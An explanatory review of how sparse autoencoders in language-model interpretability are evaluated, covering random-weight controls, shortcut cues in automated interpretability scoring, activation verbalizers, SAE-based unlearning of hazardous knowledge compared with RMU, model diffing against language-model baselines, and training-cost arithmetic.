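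In the paper's headline results, a random control scores nearly as well as the trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 versus 0.72). Results for BatchTopK, one of the SAE designs, show more of this pattern. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

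| Version | Explained variance | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single control comes close on all three, because the frozen decoder does badly at editing and the soft-frozen decoder does badly at probing. The researchers also tried two ways of drawing the random vectors and used the better one for each control.

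The paper's word "match" is therefore too strong for these results. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. These comparisons covered two models, three layers and two SAE designs, with three runs of each version. But many of the gaps are small, and a reader who saw only the trained SAE's scores would probably have attributed them entirely to learning.

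### What the frozen versions could still learn

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when and how strongly a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen and soft-frozen decoder controls leave the encoder free to learn, so their good scores don't show that the metrics give high scores to random latents. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it does worse. On single-latent probing, it reproduces 62% of the trained SAE's accuracy above chance, compared with 87% for the frozen decoder. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE's average was 0.90.

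The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about directions too. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. However, a latent can move towards a feature without reaching it. Suppose that a latent starts at $w$, at right angles to a feature $g$, with both vectors of length 1. The limit allows it to become

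$$f = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,g$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit is better evidence for the researchers' view. At 0.95, a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of only 0.31, and the SAE still scored 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on editing.

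Causal editing also has a high floor. An edit that did nothing would average about 0.5, because it would fail at the intended change but preserve everything else. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and its probes were at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527, so on that model the metric hardly separates a working SAE from a broken one. On Gemma's middle layer, the trained SAE scored 0.720, and the frozen-decoder SAE exceeded 0.5 by only about a quarter as much.

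The researchers also train a mask to select which latents to copy in an edit. With 73,728 directions to choose from, this training may often find a useful combination even when the directions are random, in which case part of the score is due to the mask.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity, then compared its latents with the true directions. When some directions were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%.

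The spread of frequencies explains much of this mismatch. The researchers drew each feature's probability of being active from between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features then account for

$$\frac{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-1.2 - 0.08 \times 4.3}}{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-5.5}} \approx 55\%$$

of all activity, where 4.3 is the width of the range in powers of ten. An SAE that learned only those features would already explain roughly half the variance.

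Making every feature equally common did not help the three weaker designs. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% from the same kind of data, so the features could be recovered. But TopK did not repeat this success on Gemma, where its frozen versions again stayed close to the trained one. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those of a real model.

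### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Korznikov and colleagues put random values into the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) instead gave the language model random weights and trained ordinary SAEs on its activations. Such a model has learned nothing about language, so the SAEs have no learned concepts to find.

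The team used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in three ways: drawing new values with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, doing the same but keeping the trained *embeddings* (the vectors with which a model first represents each token), and using the weights saved before training began. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving every token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

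They measured interpretability by *fuzzing*, in which a language model reads a latent's description and some passages with marked tokens, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. They sampled 100 latents per SAE. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. In small models, the randomised versions scored relatively poorly, and an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model had also found that interpretability scores differed between trained and random versions. Whether the metric fails to separate trained from randomised versions therefore depends on the model.

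A random network can produce readable latents because it passes along the identity of each token. If an activation is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives another sum with the same few coefficients:

$$x = \sum_j a_j g_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W g_j)$$

The directions change, but an SAE can still find them. A real network also has nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear steps preserve sparse structure and may even add to it. They did not determine which effect matters more in full-size models.

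The latents found in random networks mostly respond to a single token. One was active on "lat", whether in "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname "Dovlatov". Another was active on "small", and its automated description began "Adjectives describing size". That description makes the latent seem more abstract than it is, but it would still be enough to pick out the passages that activate the latent in a test where the other passages are random.

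Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is zero when all the activity falls on one token. It rose from layer to layer in the trained model, but was mostly lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. The trained model characteristically had some latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, so the trained SAEs had found something that the average interpretability score did not reflect.

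According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers replied that the result was valid but that the automated interpretation procedure partly explained it. That is compatible with what Heap and colleagues conclude. They claim only that high average scores don't show that SAEs capture what a trained model has learned, not that SAEs fail to capture it. They add that a random network still performs a simple computation, which its SAE may describe correctly.

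### Scoring descriptions without reading them

A scorer can sometimes pass a fuzzing test without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each positive example was a 17-token window around the latent's peak activation. The peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of these windows, so that token was almost always marked, whereas it was almost never marked in the negative examples.

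A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives) of 0.979. The language models that did the scoring averaged 0.838. The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to infer which version of the code was used and rebuild the marks from it. If the marks in the negatives were at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, not significantly better than the language models. A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and that score doesn't depend on their positions.

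Chen derives a limit on all such rules. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in positive and negative examples, no rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Drawing both sets of marks from one distribution makes TV zero and holds every such rule to 0.5. Chen did not build a test of this kind.

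The existence of a shortcut doesn't show that the language models used it. In 16 examples per scorer, the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer, because 11 positives had an unmarked centre and 5 negatives had a marked one. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of these positives and rejected all 5 negatives, so they mostly ignored this cue. It is less clear whether they ignored the number of marks, because they tended to do better on latents where the counting rule also did better. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, the noise version went through the same scoring procedure and stayed near chance, which would be surprising if the scorer had relied heavily on the marks.

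A model can learn these cues through training. Chen trained a small network on the stored examples to predict where a latent is active, and its predictions correlated at 0.526 with the true values. The same network trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that score.

Chen removed the position cue by cutting windows from ordinary web text at random offsets, then tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Over 49 latents, Jev's predictions had an average correlation with the true activity of 0.331 when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another latent's description. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore carry information about the latents. Jev ranked the latents fairly similarly on the stored examples and the new windows (rank correlation 0.73), so the shortcut casts more doubt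 on the level of published scores than on their order. But that comparison used one scorer and one SAE.

### Describing activations or the text behind them

Shuffling the descriptions tests whether a scorer uses them. In other methods, a second language model, the *verbalizer*, receives a target model's activations and answers questions about them. The equivalent control withholds the activations from the verbalizer. Researchers hope to learn what knowledge the target contains, but the activations also encode the text the target has just read, and the verbalizer has knowledge of its own.

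Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods, Patchscopes and LIT (latent interpretation tuning), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into the verbalizer's own processing of a prompt, and needs no training when the verbalizer is the same model that produced the activation. LIT inserts the activations of all tokens and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. The verbalizer had to supply facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The control gave it the original text and the question, with no activations.

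With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, the control and LIT each answered 64% of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral 8B, the control scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes scored below the control even though it produced an answer for every layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them was right.

Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbalizer could be working from the text alone. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The Llama's accuracy, averaged over the six kinds of question, was also 64%. The benchmark therefore can't show whether LIT reads the target's knowledge or just recovers the question's subject and answers from its own memory.

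To separate the two, the researchers trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. The target learned the facts, but both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes. When the researchers also trained the verbalizer on the same invented world, Patchscopes averaged 35% and LIT 24%. They then kept this verbalizer but took the activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the biographies. A verbalizer that reported only what its target had learned should have failed, but the averages were 37% and 27%. The names alone were therefore enough for the verbalizer to answer using facts from its own training.

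The scores of zero are harder to interpret, because the target may recall a person's favourite food only when asked, in which case the activations would not contain it. In the version of the test with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25%, so even a method that read activations perfectly might not have scored well. The test with an ordinary Llama as target avoids this problem, because its activations contained no knowledge of the biographies.

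Li and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment that uses questions the target and the verbalizer answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it has probably read information from them that the text did not supply.

### Weak metrics, easy tasks and methods that learned little

When a random control matches a trained method, the metric may be too coarse to detect what the method learned, the task may be so easy that anything succeeds, or the method may have learned little. To tell which, researchers also need a *positive control*, a method they know has the relevant information.

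For probing, a supervised classifier on the raw activations can test whether the task leaves room for improvement. If it also scores no better than the random SAE, the task cannot show an advantage. If it scores far above both SAEs, a better score was possible and the trained SAE did not reach it. The results of Korznikov and colleagues already rule out a ceiling for single latents, since using five latents raised the trained SAE's score from 0.721 to 0.849. A probe on the raw activations would have shown how much more improvement was possible, but they did not run one beside the frozen SAEs.

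Artificial activations are the best way to test a metric, because researchers can build a dictionary from the true features and score it. A metric that ranks this dictionary no higher than a random one is weak, regardless of what real SAEs have learned. For interpretability scores on real models, an easier experiment keeps the same latents and replaces the random negative passages with *hard negatives*, which resemble the positives but should not activate the latent. The description "adjectives describing size" would then be marked wrong if its latent did not activate on "large". Lamsiyah and colleagues count success on such tests as stronger evidence for a description than success on ordinary unseen examples. If trained SAEs scored higher than random ones on such a test, the original metric was at fault.

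Defenders of SAEs could also object that latents are useful in groups, so tests of single latents miss what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer latents one at a time, and that five-latent probes were only 3 to 8% less accurate, in relative terms, with the best control than with the trained SAE. That gap is not trivial, however, since for BatchTopK on Gemma's middle layer, the trained SAE's probes were wrong 15% of the time and the best control's 20%. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

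Random controls do perform poorly on some tasks. In a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not appear as sparse patterns in the input, whereas many language concepts do. A random network that only passes tokens along would not make such a chess concept easy to find.

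## Unlearning and open-ended discovery: choosing the task and the competitor

SAE probes rarely beat probes on raw activations, and steering with latents rarely matched a good prompt. Researchers have also tried SAEs on unlearning, where a model should lose specified knowledge and keep the rest, and on open-ended discovery, where they look for patterns in a collection of texts without specifying any in advance. In both cases, how well SAEs compare depends heavily on which test and which competing method the researchers choose.

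### Forgetting against retention

Most unlearning methods have a setting for strength. A stronger intervention removes more of the unwanted knowledge but does more damage elsewhere, so researchers plot a trade-off curve with one point per setting. One axis shows accuracy on questions the model should no longer be able to answer, and the other shows accuracy on unrelated questions.

The retention level at which a paper compares two methods affects which one wins only if their curves cross. Suppose method A cuts accuracy on hazardous questions to 50% while keeping 99% of the model's other knowledge, and to 30% while keeping 97%. Method B cuts it to 40% and 38% at the same two levels. A paper that requires 99% retention will report a win for B, and one that requires 97% will report a win for A.

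*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) was an early test of this method on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It compared sparse autoencoders with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a few layers so that hazardous text produces large activations in a fixed random direction, while activations on ordinary text stay close to their original values.

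For the SAE method, the researchers looked for latents that were often active on hazardous text but on at most about 1% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles. They clamped each chosen latent to a negative value wherever it was active, because clamping to zero had no effect. For example, when they set a latent for natural selection and adaptation to zero on a question about bats and antibiotic resistance, the model still gave the right answer more than 99% probability. When they set it to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer more than 99% probability.

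They counted only questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, to be fairly sure that it had the knowledge. This filter was imperfect. An older Gemma model passed it on 172 questions, and on 39 of those it still chose the right option under every ordering when the researchers showed it only the options, without the question.

On Gemma 2 2B, the two methods reached similar levels of forgetting. RMU did less damage to accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but the SAE method raised the model's prediction error on ordinary web text by less. Which method looked better therefore depended on the measure of retention. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, even though one measure favoured it, and that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve.

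### Intervening only on relevant inputs

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, changed the way of intervening. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), adds a *gate*, a classifier that decides whether to intervene on an input at all. They first choose about 20 latents with much larger squared activations on hazardous text than on ordinary text. For an input $x$ of $T$ tokens, they then compute the share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active:

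$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{\,t : \text{some chosen latent is active on token } t\,\}\big|$$

If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold, DSG clamps all the chosen latents to a large negative value on every token; otherwise it does not intervene. The threshold is the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on Wikipedia text, so the gate wrongly flags about 5% of Wikipedia passages.

The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions that Gemma 2 2B originally answered correctly. Lower is better, and guessing would score about 25%. Each method's result comes from the setting that reduced this accuracy most while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy on unrelated questions.

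| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping without a gate (Farrell and colleagues) | 59.2 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| DSG | 29.6 | 26.7 |

Unequal tuning can't explain DSG's lead over RMU. The researchers tried 48 settings of DSG, 150 of ungated clamping, and 280 combinations of RMU's main settings. They don't describe using a separate set of questions to choose the settings, but any luck in that choice would have favoured RMU.

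The 99% rule is very strict. The biology test has 305 unrelated questions, so a setting could get at most three wrong, and an RMU setting with four errors was ineligible however much it had unlearned. But Muhamed and colleagues also plotted every setting with at least 95% retention, and DSG was ahead of the four best competitors at every level, so its lead did not depend on the 99% cutoff.

The choice of unrelated questions is a bigger problem. In the biology test, these questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, so a gate that blocked *all* biology, including how vaccines work, would lose almost nothing on them. One of the researchers' experiments suggests that such a crude gate would do well. They searched Neuronpedia for latents matching "Biology" and clamped the top 20, without using any hazardous text. This version also beat RMU, though they chose its threshold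 from nine values by looking at the results.

A second benchmark, MUSE, is harder in this respect because the knowledge to keep resembles the knowledge to remove. In one half, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but remember a fan encyclopedia about them. DSG cut the measured knowledge of the novels by 95% without reducing retention, while RMU cut it by only 4%. The researchers planned to stop RMU's training when retention fell below 90% of the original, but retention had not fallen even after all ten epochs, so a stronger setting would probably have removed more.

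### Whether the gate or the SAE produces the gain

DSG differs from the earlier SAE method in how it chooses latents and in having a gate, and Muhamed and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Without the gate, the new choice of latents lowered accuracy on hazardous biology by about 8% on average, but strong clamping still damaged unrelated knowledge. With the gate, accuracy on unrelated questions stayed above 99%, so most of the improvement in the trade-off came from the gate.

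RMU had no such gate in front of it. One could add one by keeping both the original and the RMU weights and sending only flagged inputs to the RMU version. Let $a$ be the share of hazardous questions that the gate flags and $b$ the share of unrelated questions that it flags by mistake. If the intervention lowers accuracy from 100% to $F$ on hazardous questions and to $R$ on unrelated ones, and the flagged questions are typical, the gated version scores

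$$F_{\text{gated}} = 100(1-a) + aF, \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = 100(1-b) + bR$$

A hypothetical, aggressive RMU setting with $F = 30$ and $R = 85$ would fail the 99% rule on its own. With a gate that has $a = 0.94$ and $b = 0.03$, it would score 34.2% on hazardous questions, far better than the 50% in the table, and 99.6% on unrelated ones, which satisfies the rule. This value of $a$ is realistic because, if DSG reduces flagged questions to guessing, its score of 29.6% implies that its gate flags about 94% of hazardous questions.

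If gated RMU matched DSG, the SAE's edit would add nothing to unlearning beyond the gate. The gate also uses latents, so a test of their value would require replacing it with an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues' raw probe detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.999, so a probe would probably be a strong replacement. If DSG still outperformed a method gated by a probe, that would be good evidence that the latents help.

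Farrell and colleagues provide some evidence about the edit. They kept the SAE's encoder, which determines when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the direction of a randomly chosen latent. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage than using the original latent's direction, so the choice of direction mattered. On the older Gemma model, random directions worked equally well, so the SAE may have served only as a detector there. Farrell and colleagues also cite a finding by Arditi and Chughtai that RMU seems to work partly by detecting hazardous prompts and adding a large vector that overwrites the activations. If so, a model trained with RMU already has a rough gate in its weights, and an external one might help less than the calculation suggests.

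Muhamed and colleagues combined the two methods in one experiment, in which they fine-tuned models on the hazardous questions to see whether the knowledge would return. The RMU model quickly recovered the knowledge, while an RMU model with DSG running on top of it stayed near 25%. This result supports using both methods together, but the experiment doesn't test RMU behind a gate.

A gate also limits where the method is useful. A company that serves a model over the internet can run the gate on every request, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove it. Like DSG, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes making clamping conditional, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) continues work on unlearning while the model runs.

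### Unlearning that changes the weights

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to choose what to change, but stores the change in the model's weights. It picks latents that are more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA to suppress those latents on the hazardous text while keeping the model's activations on the harmless text close to the original. The comparison with RMU is fair because neither method needs a gate.

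The evaluation also fixes two weaknesses of the DSG test by measuring retention on biology questions from school and college exams, and by using half the questions to choose settings and the other half for the final scores. The competitors are RMU and ELM. ELM is a fine-tuning method that shifts the model's predictions on a hazardous topic towards those for a harmless one.

The researchers combine five measures in a harmonic mean:

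$$S = \frac{5}{\frac{1}{100-U} + \frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{50f} + \frac{1}{50c}}$$

Here $U$ is accuracy on hazardous questions, $R$ on harmless questions from the same field, and $M$ on general knowledge. A language model rates the unlearned model's text about the field, giving it 0 to 2 for fluency ($f$) and 0 to 2 for how well it covers the requested concept ($c$).

| Test | Untouched model | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
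|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Biology, Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 22.1 | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 61.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 2 2B | 52.6 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 49.0 |

CRISP outscores both rivals in every row, but so does the untouched model, which also outscores CRISP in the last row. There, the untouched model answers only 34% of the hazardous cybersecurity questions correctly, not far above guessing, so there was little to unlearn and any damage lowers the score. The combined score gives forgetting too little weight to settle which method unlearns best, since it ranks an untouched model above two established unlearning methods.

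The separate measures are more informative. On biology with Llama, CRISP forgot more than RMU (30.9% against 34.5% on hazardous questions) and retained more in the same field (74.1% against 67.8%). On Gemma, RMU forgot slightly more and CRISP retained more.

Most of CRISP's lead in the combined score comes from fluency. If RMU had CRISP's fluency rating on biology with Llama, its score would rise from 52.5 to 58.5, close to CRISP's 60.1. CRISP includes a separate training term that keeps the model's text on the topic fluent, using a small set of sentences written by Claude. That term doesn't need an SAE, so adding it to RMU would show how much of the lead comes from choosing latents, just as adding a gate would for DSG.

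### Discovery as a different task

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) observe that the negative results on classification, steering and unlearning all come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept and the method acts on it. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to tasks in which the method has to find the concept. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher doesn't know the concept is relevant, as when someone may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

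They also explain why SAEs would do worse in the older comparisons. A reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activation it was built from, so a probe on the raw activation starts with an advantage. For steering, they give the same reason as Jørgensen and Hansen, that chat models are trained to follow instructions.

Their main example of success is HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues for finding concepts that predict an outcome, such as engagement with a headline or the party behind a speech in Congress. An SAE trained on the texts supplies candidate concepts, and a language model describes them. The headline latents include ones for protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions, and one of the speech latents activates on complaints that Congress is doing nothing.

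A supervised probe can't compete directly on this task. A probe trained on clicks can predict them, but it learns a long list of weights rather than a list of concepts. Training one to detect surprise instead requires somebody to have already thought of surprise. Probes can still lead to some discoveries, since running a trained probe over ordinary text can expose a pattern, as it did with punctuation, but only one per label.

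The natural competitor is a language model that reads some popular and unpopular headlines and proposes what distinguishes them. For a fair comparison, the researcher should give both methods the same texts, take the same number of proposals from each, and score every proposal on new headlines. Scoring on new headlines matters particularly for the SAE, which offers thousands of candidates. But the SAE can process every headline in a large collection and count how often each latent is active, whereas a language model may have to work from a sample.

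### A language model as the competitor

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to several kinds of data analysis, including finding differences between two language models. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes both models' answers, and an SAE turns each answer into a list of latent values. The latents whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers become hypotheses, such as "model A uses more tables".

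*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one that uses only language models. Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the test did not come from people with an interest in seeing SAEs fail.

Their language-model method is more structured than a single default prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two answers to each of 1,000 real user requests, lists qualitative differences and notes which model shows each one more strongly. A clustering program groups similar differences, and Gemini writes one short, testable hypothesis per group. The researchers drop any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

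Kempf and colleagues also improved the SAE method. The original gave the reading model only the answers, so "Yes, you should do it" looked the same whatever the user had asked. They added the user's request, raised the number of SAE hypotheses from 10 to 40 to roughly match the other method, and used Gemini to label and summarise the latents.

A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each hypothesis on 500 new requests. *Frequency* $f$ is the share of requests on which the described behaviour appears, and *accuracy* $\alpha$ is how often the hypothesis then names the right model. Earlier work had used a single score, which in these terms is roughly

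$$f\,(2\alpha - 1)$$

Very different findings can get the same score. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of answers and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every answer and is right 55% of the time.

The researchers compared three pairs of models:

| Models compared | Found with language models only | Found with the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter answers, invented facts | Harmful advice, aggressive business strategies |
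| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter and repetitive answers, invented facts | Shorter and repetitive answers |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in one, a narrative style in the other | More tables and mathematical notation in one |

Only the language-model method detected that the retrained Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method described the extra mathematics in the newer Gemini more explicitly, and the researchers confirmed this difference by counting formulas. Kempf and colleagues describe overall accuracy as comparable, but on the two Gemini versions the SAE's hypotheses averaged 72.3% accuracy and the language model's 63.4%.

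The language-model method led most consistently on abstraction, which three other language models rated from 1 to 5. Its hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the SAE's between 2.4 and 3.5. For the same difference between two Gemini versions, the language-model method reported that the newer one "uses tables", while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. But the raters were told that abstraction is not a measure of quality, and someone looking for a formatting bug might prefer to know about the pipes and hyphens.

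Neither method found the assumption about gender. The researchers checked why and found that only 57 of the 1,000 requests were likely to bring it out. Even on those, the retrained model didn't assume a female user significantly more often than the original did. We can therefore learn little about either method from this failure. That leaves only one planted behaviour that could have separated the methods, and both found it. The other scores measure only the hypotheses a method produced, so they can't show when it missed a difference, which is the most important failure in discovery.

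These results are closer to a draw than a defeat for SAEs. They show that SAEs have a strong competitor in discovery and had no general advantage over it on this task. The task was to find differences between models, so the results could be different for finding predictors of an outcome such as clicks.

### When a change of task is reasonable

Researchers built SAEs to find features without labels, which is a good defence of moving to a new task after losing at the old one, even if the move can look like an excuse. They were also already using latents to find faults in datasets before Peng and colleagues made their argument. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable vocabulary of latents can help with exploration even when it doesn't improve prediction.

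The argument against the move is that Peng and colleagues distinguished known from unknown concepts after the results were in. The distinction was drawn to fit those results, so they are weak evidence for it. Some later results count against it. The DSG and CRISP papers report wins when acting on known concepts, as do Arad and colleagues in steering. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may have potential there too, and claim only that the negative results should not discourage work on discovery.

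That claim is reasonable, but the stronger claim, that SAEs are especially powerful for discovery, needs the same kind of comparison that the probing claim failed. It is legitimate to leave out the supervised probe because it can't do the task, but another method has to replace it. Without one, SAEs could hardly fail, since almost any large set of readable latents will contain a few that look like discoveries.

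A better test would plant different hidden behaviours in, say, fifty models, confirm that each behaviour shows up in the model's answers to the chosen requests, and count how many each method finds within the same number of hypotheses. The SAE would have a fair chance to win by finding behaviours that a language model overlooks, and the researchers would know how many both had missed.

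## Training cost, inference cost and evidence from deployed systems

The scores in these comparisons don't account for the compute each method needs for training and inference. A small gain in accuracy may not justify a large increase in compute, and a method that only matches another may still be the better choice if it needs a thousandth as much.

### A cost formula

Suppose that a company uses one method for $N$ tasks, such as detecting spam, fraud and abuse. Its total cost is

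$$C = F + N\,(s + rQ)$$

The company pays the fixed cost $F$ once, for example to train a dictionary. Each task adds a set-up cost $s$, mostly for labelling examples, and $Q$ queries that cost $r$ each.

Separate probes for each task have no fixed cost. With D for the dictionary and P for the probes, the two totals are equal when $F + N(s_D + r_D Q) = N(s_P + r_P Q)$. Solving for $N$ gives the number of tasks at which the dictionary breaks even:

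$$N^* = \frac{F}{(s_P - s_D) - (r_D - r_P)\,Q}$$

The denominator is the net compute the dictionary saves on each task, which is the set-up compute it saves minus any extra compute needed to run it. If this is zero or negative, the dictionary never recovers the compute used to train it, however many tasks share it.

Suppose a dictionary costs $100,000 to train. A probe needs 2,000 labels for each task at 10 cents each, or $200. With the dictionary, someone picks a latent by its description and checks it on 200 labelled examples, which costs $20. If running costs are equal, the dictionary saves $180 per task and breaks even at about 556 tasks. If running the dictionary costs an extra $5 per million queries and each task receives 10 million queries, the saving falls to $130 and the break-even point rises to about 769 tasks. At 36 million queries per task, the dictionary saves nothing.

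The price of labels matters even more. If experts charge $2 per label, the probe costs $4,000 to set up and the latent costs $400, so the dictionary breaks even at 28 tasks.

This calculation assumes that both methods are accurate enough and that the dictionary saves labels. If an SAE probe needs the same labels as a raw probe, as it did in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, $s_D$ equals $s_P$ and the dictionary can't break even. Picking a latent by its description does save labels, but in AxBench such latents were much worse detectors than difference-in-means.

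The fixed cost $F$ is close to zero for someone who downloads a public dictionary, but a laboratory deciding whether to train one has to count all of it.

### Training a shared dictionary

The Gemma Scope collection, which supplied AxBench's latents, shows how much compute this one-time training can take. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) reports that the collection has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and that each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

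The storage follows from the size of an activation. In the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, each activation has 3,584 entries, and the team stored each entry in 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens at one place in the model, that makes

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 104 tebibytes, in line with the 100 that Lieberum and colleagues report. They found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them. Several SAEs could then train on the same saved data.

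A linear probe needs very little compute by comparison. Most of it goes into running the language model on the labelled texts. At two operations per parameter per token, 1,000 texts of 100 tokens take

$$2 \times 9 \times 10^9 \times 10^5 = 1.8 \times 10^{15} \text{ operations}$$

Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A fifth of that compute would cover about 35 million runs of about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ operations each, or roughly one run for each latent in Gemma Scope.

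But a single task doesn't need the whole collection. Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer and sublayer of two models to help researchers trace computations from layer to layer, which a spam filter doesn't require. The largest SAEs for the 9-billion-parameter model have 7.5 billion weights each, nearly as many as the model itself. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training one of them on 16 billion tokens took about $7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, around 1% of the total, not counting the compute used to produce the activations.

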